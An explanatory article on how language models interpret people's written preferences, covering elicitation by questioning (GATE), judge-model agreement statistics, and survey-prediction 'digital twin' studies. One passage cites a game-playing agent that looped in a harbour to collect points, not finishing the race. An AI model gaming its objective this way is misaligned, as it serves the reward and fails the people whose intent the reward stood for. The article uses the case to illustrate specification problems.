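# Using a second model to act on what a person said they want

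## From a person's words to a model's decisions

Language models now make many decisions based on what a person has said they want. For example, a model may rank tomorrow's articles using a reader's one-sentence description of the news they like, or grade ten thousand answers using a company's description of a good answer. The people who wrote these descriptions see few of the resulting decisions and would have made some of them differently. It is hard to tell whether a wrong decision came from the description or from the model's reading of it, because the decision looks the same either way.

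The process begins with what the person wants, which nobody else can observe directly. *Elicitation*, through questions, a form or free writing, turns this into a *statement*, which may be an interview transcript, a description, a set of principles or a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). A model called the *interpreter* then reads the statement and produces decisions, scores or predictions. Often another model has conducted the interview or written the answers under review, which makes the interpreter a second model, but one model can do both jobs. To check the interpreter, researchers have the person decide some test cases too, and use those decisions as the *reference answers*.

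Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put the chain into symbols. A person's preferences are a function f that assigns a response to every input, say a score to every article. Elicitation produces a statement s, and a model that has read s becomes a predictor f̂(s). A good procedure keeps the following quantity small, on average over people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

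C is the time and effort the statement takes, A is the average gap between the person's responses and the predictor's, and α and β set how much each counts. A compares only the two ends of the chain, so a large gap is evidence that the chain as a whole worked poorly, but it doesn't show which link failed.

### Why a model decides at all

Most uses involve too many cases for people to decide each one themselves. The older approach in machine learning was to have people label a sample of cases and train a model on the labels. Labeling is laborious, and the labels leave much about what a person wants unclear. As Li and colleagues point out, a few tennis articles marked "interesting" may not show whether the user would also enjoy satire about tennis.

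A person's words can cover cases that don't exist yet, as "not finance" covers headlines that nobody has written. But words can be ambiguous, since someone who says they enjoy tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve. People also don't fully know their own preferences, struggle to put them into words, and can't anticipate every awkward case.

Recommendation systems already use statements of this kind. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that stores each user's interests as phrases in ordinary language. A model infers most of them from recent activity, and the user can add or suppress phrases. The system stores the user's changes separately so that later inference cannot silently undo them. This separation also matters when assigning blame, because the user never stated the interests that the model guessed from clicks.

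### One wrong rating, three causes

Suppose a reader types "I like science news but not finance" into a news app. The next morning, the interpreter has to give a yes or no rating to the headline "AI company's shares fall 9% after cautious forecast". It rates the headline no, but the reader says yes when asked directly.

Perhaps the reader follows everything about artificial intelligence, including how its companies are doing, and was thinking of mortgage rates and pension tips when ruling out finance. The sentence didn't say so, and a careful human assistant given the same sentence would also have rejected a story about share prices. This is a *specification failure*, meaning that the statement lacks the information needed to reach the decision the person wants.

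Suppose the reader adds an exception, "I like science news but not finance, unless it's about AI." The headline should now be rated yes. If the interpreter still rates it no because it matched "shares" to "finance" and ignored the exception, the error is an *interpretation failure*, meaning that the statement contained the necessary information but the interpreter made the wrong decision.

The reader may also have no settled view. They might have said yes to a headline on a morning when AI was all over the news, but would say no to the same headline a week later. This part of the error comes from the reader's *own inconsistency*, and no statement or interpreter could have matched both answers.

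The app's records look the same in all three cases, with the model answering no to a headline and the reader answering yes, but the remedies differ. A specification failure calls for better questions, an interpretation failure for a better model or prompt, and inconsistency for lower expectations. To tell them apart, somebody has to reread the statement and ask the reader again. With enough repeated answers, the total error can also be split mathematically. Correct ratings are no easier to trace, because an interpreter can guess that people who like science news tend to like AI stories and be right about this reader without any help from the statement.

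A poor statement is sometimes hard to tell from a poor reading. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in written research plans, separates incompleteness, where a required part is absent, from ambiguity, where a part is present but has several plausible readings. The reader's first sentence has both defects. It makes no exception for AI, and "finance" could mean household money or anything that mentions a share price. Either defect is a specification failure if someone reading the statement carefully could not tell which way to decide.

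That relies heavily on an imaginary careful reader, and real people will disagree about what such a reader would conclude. Researchers still use this approach. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) check, for each wrong prediction, whether the transcript contains a passage that would materially change the probability a careful reader gives to at least one of the options.

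### Ideal, design and revealed specification

AI safety research has older terms for a similar problem. Ortega and Maini distinguished ideal, design and revealed specification in 2018, and Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the terms with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, in this case that the mug arrives within a certain time and nothing breaks. The *design specification* is the proxy the designer actually builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The *revealed specification* is how the system behaves in use.

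In the news app, the ideal specification corresponds to what the reader wants, the design specification to the sentence they typed, and the revealed specification to the ratings. A specification failure is then a mismatch between what the reader wants and the sentence, and an interpretation failure is a mismatch between the sentence and the ratings. The correspondence is close, but it fails in a few places.

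One difference is the medium. The older scheme was developed around objective functions, which are mathematical expressions that a learning algorithm optimises. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing game that looped endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, because looping earned more points than finishing the race. The algorithm had only the points to go on. A language model given the phrase "not finance" can also draw on a great deal of knowledge about what people usually mean by such phrases, and can sometimes reach the right rating from a bad statement. This is more like inverse reward design, a method in which the system treats its objective as one piece of evidence about what is good and not as the whole truth.

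A designer writes the design specification, whereas the reader writes the statement and the app's developer adds a prompt that tells the interpreter how to use it. If the reader's statement was sufficient and the developer's prompt garbled it, the failure is on the interpreter's side. An incomplete statement is not always the reader's fault either, since a reader who knew that the app took "finance" literally would have typed something else. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) uses "specification alignment" for the user's task of conveying intent correctly and completely, and includes under it the system's task of conveying its abilities and limits to the user.

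The older scheme also doesn't account for a person's inconsistency. An ideal specification is fixed by definition, but a reference answer is what a person said on a particular day, and they might answer differently on another.

### How models came to act as judges

The practice of using a model in place of a human judge spread because chatbots were hard to test. By 2023 people clearly preferred chat assistants to the raw models they were built on, but standard tests, which were mostly short questions with checkable answers, barely distinguished the two. Human raters could distinguish them, but they were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a question and two answers and had it pick the better answer or declare a tie.

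"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes on answers to them from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and the other models did worse.

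In that experiment, GPT-4's judgments were meant to match what voters in general liked, and it had no statement from any particular person. Much of the later work supplies written criteria. A *judge* here is an interpreter that scores or ranks texts against those criteria. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used a model to compare answers against written principles in 2022.

### Measuring how good the decisions are

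The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of test cases on which the interpreter's decision matches the reference answer. Accuracy is nearly impossible to interpret on its own, because whether 70% is good depends on what a predictor could score without the person's statement and on how well people predict their own decisions.

The *majority baseline* is the score from predicting, for everyone, the answer most people give. For each participant, Su and colleagues use the most common answer among all the others. The *no-information baseline* is the interpreter's score when it answers the same questions as an ordinary respondent would, without any information about the person. It measures how well the model can predict answers from its training alone. If an interpreter given the person's statement does no better than these two baselines, the statement has not detectably improved its predictions.

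The upper bound is the *retest ceiling*, which measures how well a person's first answers predict their own later answers. Designers of recommender systems encountered it some time ago. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) starts from the finding that users rate the same films differently at different times. The "magic barrier" is the resulting limit on accuracy.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report almost the full set of yardsticks for one task, predicting 1,052 Americans' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes.

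| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given a two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview raises accuracy about ten points above the majority baseline, half of the twenty-point gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Dividing accuracy by the ceiling gives a more impressive 87%, but always guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 75% by the same method.

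The ceiling is a practical limit, and a model can in principle exceed it by predicting people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Suppose the reader would say yes to a certain headline on four days out of five. Two of their answers, given independently, match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while an interpreter that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. No model in this study exceeded the ceiling, not even one that the researchers had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which reached 75.2%. A retest picks up real changes of mind as well as carelessness, so a longer gap between sittings tends to lower the ceiling.

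Accuracy has another weakness, which shows when one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both parties answered at random while keeping their own proportions of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Let the reader and an interpreter each rate ten headlines:

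| Reader's answers | Interpreter's ratings | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes, 8 no | No to everything | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 2 yes, one of them correct | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 5 yes, four of them correct | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

The interpreter in the top row never finds an article the reader wants, yet its raw agreement is as high as the others'. Published results show a gap of the same size between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. The gap was larger when Su and colleagues had two models sort the same prediction errors into four categories. The models agreed on 91% of the errors, but kappa was 0.58 because one category took most of the cases.

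Statisticians define chance agreement in more than one way. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart-rate recordings and agree on 17. Kappa is 0.70, 0.69 or 0.68, depending on whether chance agreement is calculated from a fair coin, each doctor's own rate of "abnormal" verdicts (Cohen's version) or their average rate.

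*Krippendorff's alpha* builds on the average rate and adds a correction for small samples. For the interpreter that rejects everything, it gives −0.06, slightly worse than chance. The general formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the expected disagreement. According to *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), alpha can handle any number of raters and missing answers, and on a graded scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. By convention, a value of at least 0.80 is satisfactory, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

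Early judge results look weaker after correction for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some as recent as spring 2026, and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance accounts for only part of that drop. Ties probably explain a good part of it too, because the paper's raw agreement excludes them and its kappa apparently includes them. A rough check with Zheng and colleagues' own figures supports this. Correcting 85% agreement for a random level of 50% gives 0.70, while correcting 66% for a random level of 33%, with ties counted, gives 0.49.

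The same experiments show why a judge's consistency should not be mistaken for accuracy. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, two of the judges gave almost the same verdicts each time, but both strongly favoured answers in one position.

When nearly every answer is the same, kappa can be low or vary widely even though the raters almost always agree, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true answer is known. It prefers to average the accuracy on true yeses with the accuracy on true noes, which would give the interpreter that rejects everything 50%. This argument is persuasive where a true answer exists, but a person's reference answers are not quite ground truth. They are the best available guide to what that person wants,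 though some would change if the person were asked again.

Kappa also cannot replace the majority baseline. Suppose most readers reject pension stories and accept stories about space telescopes. An interpreter that gives everyone these popular answers, without using anything the reader typed, will still reach a respectable kappa with the reader in the example, because most of its yeses and noes match that reader's.

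## A model that questions a user and then predicts the user's choices

In *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE, a model questions people about their preferences. Without those questions, people writing down their preferences have to guess what information the model will need. Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and published the final version in 2025. In their study, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, questioned people for up to five minutes, read the transcript, and predicted how each person would judge a separate set of cases.

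An *elicitation policy* is any procedure that draws a statement out of a person. "Write a paragraph about your tastes" is one policy, and "answer whatever the model asks" is another. The objective from the previous section weighs the effort a policy demands, C, against the mismatch it leaves, A. One way to measure the mismatch is

A(f, f̂) = Eₓ|f(x) − f̂(x)|

This is the distance between the person's response and the prediction, averaged over cases x. C could be the number of words the person types. Li and colleagues capped C at five minutes per person and compared policies by the remaining mismatch, rather than trying to minimise both together.

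### The experiment

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of model-generated question with three older methods.

| Method | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labels news articles drawn at random |
| Active learning | Labels articles that an algorithm takes in turn from 15 clusters of similar ones |
| User-written prompt | Writes a paragraph describing their preferences |
| GATE, generated examples | Judges cases that the model invents, such as an article on fusion cuisine |
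| GATE, yes-or-no questions | Answers questions such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" |
| GATE, open-ended questions | Answers questions such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them |

Early trials also allowed free conversation, but GPT-4 repeated itself or lost track of the task, so the researchers kept to one type of question per person. The active-learning baseline is weaker than its name suggests, because the algorithm works through its clusters regardless of the person's answers. But in trials with simulated users, choosing the articles that a model was least sure about did no better.

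In the test cases, participants said whether they would read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread was morally permissible in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed email address. Email addresses have an official standard, but the reference answers were the participants' own intuitions. The two labelling methods need a stock of real examples, so they were used only in the article task. Each of the 388 participants used one method on one task, which left 19 to 31 people per combination.

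### Scoring probabilities

In pilot runs, GPT-4 often gave the same yes-or-no prediction for the entire test set. Li and colleagues suspected that its threshold for predicting yes was badly set, so they asked it instead for the probability that the person would say yes. Their score, *p(correct)*, is the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 predicts yes with probability 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when the person says no. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, p(correct) equals 1 − |f(x) − f̂(x)|, so a higher average means a smaller A.

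The researchers also wanted to reward speed, so they had GPT-4 make its predictions from the transcript as it stood after each minute. They plotted the improvement over its predictions with no transcript and took the area under the curve, which favors a method that reaches a given score in two minutes over one that takes five.

p(correct) has a flaw, which is that it rewards confidence. Suppose an interpreter leans the right way on seven headlines out of ten. If it always gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%, its average p(correct) is 0.54. If it gives 90% with the same leanings, the score rises to 0.66, although it knows nothing more about the reader. A long transcript could raise the score simply by making the model bolder.

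Li and colleagues also report a measure without this flaw, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case. The overall pattern held, but the gains were much noisier and also smaller, particularly for open-ended questions. They attribute this to GPT-4 giving inconsistent probabilities from one question to the next, though bolder predictions could produce the same pattern.

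### Where questions helped

In the article and email tasks, open-ended questions beat every method outside GATE, but did not always beat the other forms of GATE. In the bread-stealing task, they only matched the user-written prompts. All three forms of GATE improved on the predictions GPT-4 made without a transcript, although in the email task only the improvement from generated examples was statistically significant.

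Part of GATE's advantage was speed. When the researchers compared scores at the end of the five minutes instead of the area under the curve, GATE generally still led, but many of the differences were no longer significant. Users seem to have given most of the useful information early.

Participants rated answering GATE's questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less, especially when they only had to judge an example or answer yes or no. People who wrote paragraphs overestimated how complete their paragraphs were. In the article task, their average rating of how well they had covered the important issues fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. In the bread task, it fell only from 5.4 to 4.8. Perhaps people can cover one narrow moral question fairly well unaided, which would leave less for a questioner to add. Su and colleagues also found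 little sign in later interviews that adaptive follow-up questions help with dilemmas.

In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with user-written prompts than with no statement at all. The drop may be noise, but Li and colleagues found participants whose rules contradicted their own judgments. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted an address ending in ".edu". This is a specification failure, because anyone who followed the rule would have rejected that address.

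A model's questions might also change what people want, and so make its own predictions come true. To check, the researchers compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after GATE with the share after writing a prompt, and found they were about the same. The questions therefore probably didn't push people in one direction overall. But shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, and nobody judged the test cases both before and after being questioned.

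The researchers repeated part of the article task with Mixtral, an open model, and it did about as well as GPT-4 at both asking questions and predicting choices. But its conversations could be odd. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running, it asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

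### What a fixed interpreter can show

In the main experiment, the same version of GPT-4 read every statement. If it predicts choices better from the transcripts of open-ended questions than from the paragraphs, the likely reason is that the transcripts contain more information it can use. The design is therefore good for ranking ways of asking, but the ranking is for that version of GPT-4. Another model might make better use of a list of labelled examples, for instance.

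The design is much less informative about what causes the remaining errors. Suppose the open-ended transcripts gave an average p(correct) of 0.7. The missing 0.3 could come from preferences the person never mentioned, sentences GPT-4 misread, careless answers on the test, or sensible caution about cases nobody could predict. Better questions reduce this shortfall, but they don't show how much of what remains is due to misreading. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the transcripts the same and change the model that reads them, or have people make predictions from the same transcripts.

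The paper also lacks two of the yardsticks from the previous section. Participants judged the test cases only once, so there is no retest ceiling, and the zero point is GPT-4's own guess instead of the majority baseline. The paper does report that answers to a test case had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, where 0 means everyone agreed and 1 means an even split. Giving everyone the most common answer would therefore have been right between 62% and 77% of the time.

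In two follow-ups, Li and colleagues changed the model that predicts the user's choices from the transcripts. One was the Mixtral test. In the other, they gave the existing transcripts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Open-ended questions still beat every baseline on articles but fell behind on email addresses. The transcripts were the same, so the weaker result must come from how GPT-4o interpreted them.

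They blame GPT-4o's greater sensitivity to noisy answers and give an example. A user was asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign and said no, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 had predicted this and GPT-4o had not. But the answer need not be noise, because "no" can mean that a period isn't required, which is compatible with accepting an address that has one. In that case the transcript was sound and GPT-4o misread it, so this would be an interpretation failure. If the user meant that periods are forbidden, it was a specification failure, and GPT-4 was right only because it disregarded the answer.

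Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Current models may misread users less often and may need to ask different questions.

### Newer models that ask questions

Follow-up work has mostly studied which questions models ask and whether they ask at all. Nearly all of it simulates users with a second model that plays a person with hidden preferences. Li and colleagues had tested simulated users on GATE. The simulations produced much the same ranking of methods as real participants for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments.

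Models ask few questions by default. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) had 21 models explain problems to simulated users with different preferences, such as how much jargon they wanted. The models could ask questions in up to five turns but asked only 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, the personalised answer fitted the user worse than a generic one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that, on workplace tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

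Asking more questions does not reliably improve results. In *LHAW* (2026), a judge model found needless requests for clarification in 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that contained questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

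*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also trained the questioner. For each task and simulated user, the questioner produced ten conversations, and another model that could see the user's profile wrote an ideal answer. Training then favoured the conversation that made this answer most probable over the one that made it least probable. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model's final answers to the untrained model's 83% of the time, compared with 74% for an earlier method that learned only from good conversations.

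Dou and Liu scored the questions separately from the final answers. After the second round of training, better questions no longer reliably led to better answers, and some conversations with good questions ended in a bad answer. Those cases look like interpretation failures, though the question score itself depends on how an untrained model reads the conversation.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that each asked up to five questions and predicted the user's full set of preferences. For every method, GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer to suit the predicted preferences, so the final step was fixed, much as in the main GATE experiment. The paper scored answers on a scale where 0% is the quality of a generic answer and 100% is the quality of an answer written from the user's true preferences.

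| How the preferences were predicted | Score across four subjects |
|---|---|
| Small language model, prompted to ask | 18–31% |
| The same model, trained by trial and error | 55–76% |
| Average preferences of other users, no questions | 72–82% |
| CAPE, the new method | 77–87% |

CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it asks next about formal definitions. Most of its advantage comes from these correlations, and choosing questions adaptively saves only about one question compared with choosing them at random. The prompted model's low score shows why a questioner needs to be compared with the majority baseline, but its questions may still have been useful, since it had no data about other users. The scale also misses one kind of interpretation failure, because the 100% mark already includes any mistakes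 GPT-4.1 makes when given the true preferences.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tries to locate the failures. It tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. When simulated users put each task in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones, the average share of the original requirements that the models met fell from 0.689 to 0.441.

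Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting did not improve its scores on the reworded tasks, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. The simulated users were partly responsible, since 78% of their answers across the main experiment added details that were not in the task.

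In 1,230 runs, a model did worse on the reworded request than on the original. In 59.9% of these runs, it had worked on something the user mentioned but got it wrong. In 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the user had asked to see a draft or to finish the job themselves, and the model failed the test because it followed that request.

These figures suggest that missing information was the smaller problem, but they don't measure misreading, because the 59.9% also includes any run in which the model understood the request but filled in a form wrongly. The split also depends on another model's labels for what each user had mentioned. Two human annotators agreed with those labels 88% and 85% of the time, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.20. Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, as it did here, but many runs could still be in the wrong group.

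## Predicting survey answers from a long interview

GATE's conversations lasted at most five minutes and covered only the task the model then had to make predictions about. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, with no single task in mind. A language model then used the transcripts to predict how these people would answer surveys, play games for money and respond to experiments.

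The first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) reported that the model reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model that predicts better, and it gives that kind of ratio less prominence. Other researchers have found that a model can score almost as high with very little information about the individual.

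### The interviews and the tests

The interviewer followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. The script began with the person's life story, then covered family, health, money, policing, religion and politics. Park and colleagues chose a script written by other researchers so that they could not tailor the questions to their own tests. After each reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up. On average, it added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

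Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS) and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, played five economic games with real stakes, such as dividing a sum with another player, and took part in reruns of five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated all of these tasks.

In the current version, the interpreter is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It reads one person's transcript and up to four questions at a time, and predicts how that person would answer. For comparison, it also made predictions from demographics alone (age, gender, race and politics), from the person's other survey answers, and from the interview and survey answers together. The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated something in the interview. Including them would have raised the accuracy of the interview-based predictions from 69.4% to 72.4%.

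| Task | Same prediction for everyone | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey | The same people, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality, average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The interview helped a good deal with the GSS, somewhat with personality and not at all with the games. The person's other survey answers did just as well as the interview on the GSS (69.3%). When the researchers randomly removed 80% of the interview transcript, GSS accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

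To help explain the gain, Opus 5.5 reread 200 transcripts and labeled whether each GSS answer was stated in them or could be inferred. Participants had given the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions and had said enough to infer it for another 31%. For instance, one person mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, which makes it unlikely that they have a supervisor at work. For questions about social and moral attitudes, the combined share was only 24%. In the games, the model found any basis for a prediction in only 5.5% of cases.

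The errors in the games therefore look mostly like specification failures, because people had said almost nothing that would show how they divide money with others. But the same model made the predictions and assigned the labels, so it could have missed the same clue in both tasks. Su and colleagues' audit of one-hour interviews examines such errors one by one. The interview should not have helped with answers labelled as neither given nor implied, yet predictions from it were still 5 points more accurate on those answers than predictions from demographics.

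### Dividing by a person's own consistency

The 85% figure is a *normalised accuracy*:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the predictions / accuracy of the person's own retest

Suppose Ana gives the same answer both times to 90% of the questions, and the model predicts 72% of her answers. The model's score for Ana is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. Ben repeats only 60% of his answers and the model predicts 54%, so its score for him is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. The model gets fewer of Ben's answers right but scores higher on him because the ratio is meant to adjust for how consistently each person answers. This is reasonable, since the model shouldn't be marked down for Ben's inconsistency.

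But a predictor can also get a high ratio without using any information about the individual, as the 75% for always guessing the most common GSS answer showed. If the most common answers match 54% of Ben's, guessing them would give the same 0.90 without an interview.

Averaging can also inflate the normalised scores. For personality, the combined interview and survey score 1.00, which implies that the model predicted people's answers as well as their own earlier answers did. Dividing the model's correlation of 0.86 by the retest correlation of 0.95 gives only 0.91. The figures probably differ because the paper calculates the ratio for each person before averaging, so a few people with erratic retests can raise the average. The current version reports the raw scores and the retest side by side in the main text and puts the ratios in an appendix.

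### From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5

The appendix also gives results for GPT-4o on the same transcripts. With the interview, its accuracy on the GSS was 65.6%, against 69.4% for Opus 5.5. The difference is small in normalised accuracy (0.83 against 0.88) but large when measured by how much of the distance from the majority baseline to the retest ceiling each model covered (31% against 50%).

GPT-4o's results also show why demographics make a poor baseline. With demographics alone, it scored 56.2%, which is worse than predicting the most common answer for everyone. The interview therefore appeared to add 9.4 points, but it beat that simple prediction by only 6.3.

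The transcripts did not change, so the improvement must come from the interpreter. Opus 5.5 may not be better at reading interviews, though, because accuracy rose about as much without them. It rose by 4.2 points with demographics alone and 4.4 with survey answers, compared with 3.9 with the interview and 4.5 with both the interview and survey answers. A model that had only learned more about how Americans answer surveys would produce the same pattern. The two models also had different prompts, because GPT-4o received extra notes on each person and had to reason through every answer option.

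In the games, the newer model did not make better use of the interview. With the interview, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.51 for the older model and 0.48 for the newer one. With demographics alone, it rose from 0.45 to 0.56.

### New questions for people who had answered 500

A *digital twin* is a model that has one person's data in its prompt and answers on that person's behalf. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sceptical test of such twins. The researchers invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. Those questions took about 145 minutes, slightly longer than Park and colleagues' interviews. For the new test, 1,784 people took part in 19 preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share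 a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and answered the new questions as that person's "twin". Peng and colleagues measured the distance between each prediction and the real answer as a share of the scale's range, then subtracted it from 1 to get accuracy. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, accuracy was 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers across participants, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

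| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model more than 500 answers instead of 14 facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The correlation improved to 0.197, which is still weak. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, and the best setting reached a correlation of only 0.232.

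The two measures can diverge, as Peng and colleagues illustrate with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built only from demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins built from fuller data might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so both sets of twins are equally accurate, but only the fuller twins correctly identify who feels less in control. Accuracy can therefore understate or overstate how well a twin captures a person.

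The twins also resembled each other too much. Their answers varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Some of this is expected, because when a prediction is uncertain, staying near the middle keeps the expected error low. But a researcher who used the twins in place of a survey would conclude that people agree more than they do.

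### Scoring only the differences between people

Predicting the popular answers for everyone can earn a respectable kappa, and it also scores well on graded ratings. Suppose three readers rate a headline about a space telescope 90, 80 and 70 out of 100, and one about pension rules 10, 20 and 30. An interpreter that predicts 80 and 20 for every reader is off by less than 7 points on average and correctly ranks the telescope headline first for each of them, but its predictions don't distinguish one reader from another.

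Real surveys have this structure, because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone and others get low ones. In the personality results above, for example, Opus 5.5's predictions from demographics alone correlated at 0.73 with people's trait scores, but their average error was the same as for predicting the sample mean for everyone. Park and colleagues calculated that correlation across the five traits within each person, so the model could get a high correlation by predicting higher scores for the traits that people in general score high on.

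Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed this advantage. They took models' predictions for four public datasets, using three sets of predictions that were already released and generating the fourth with a released model. They compared these predictions with the *item mean*, the average of other participants' answers to the same question. They then subtracted the item mean from both the predictions and the real answers, and measured how much of the remaining variation the model explained.

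| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variation between people explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The earlier survey of the same pool of people, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social science experiments, a model trained on 170 of them | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

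The item mean did best in all four. In the second row, its accuracy was 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the model. A paper that reported only the 89.0% would give the impression that the model had learned a lot about these individuals.

The low figures in the last column could simply mean that people's differences from the average are mostly noise. In the second dataset, participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could check. They split each answer into three parts:

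answer = item mean + lasting difference + noise

Lasting differences made up 61.2% of the variation between people, and noise made up the other 38.8%. No predictor could be expected to explain more than the 61.2%, and the model explained 5.3%. Of the 61.2 points, 6.4 were a general tendency to give high or low answers. The other 54.8 were specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of that question-specific part, and the model recovered about 10%.

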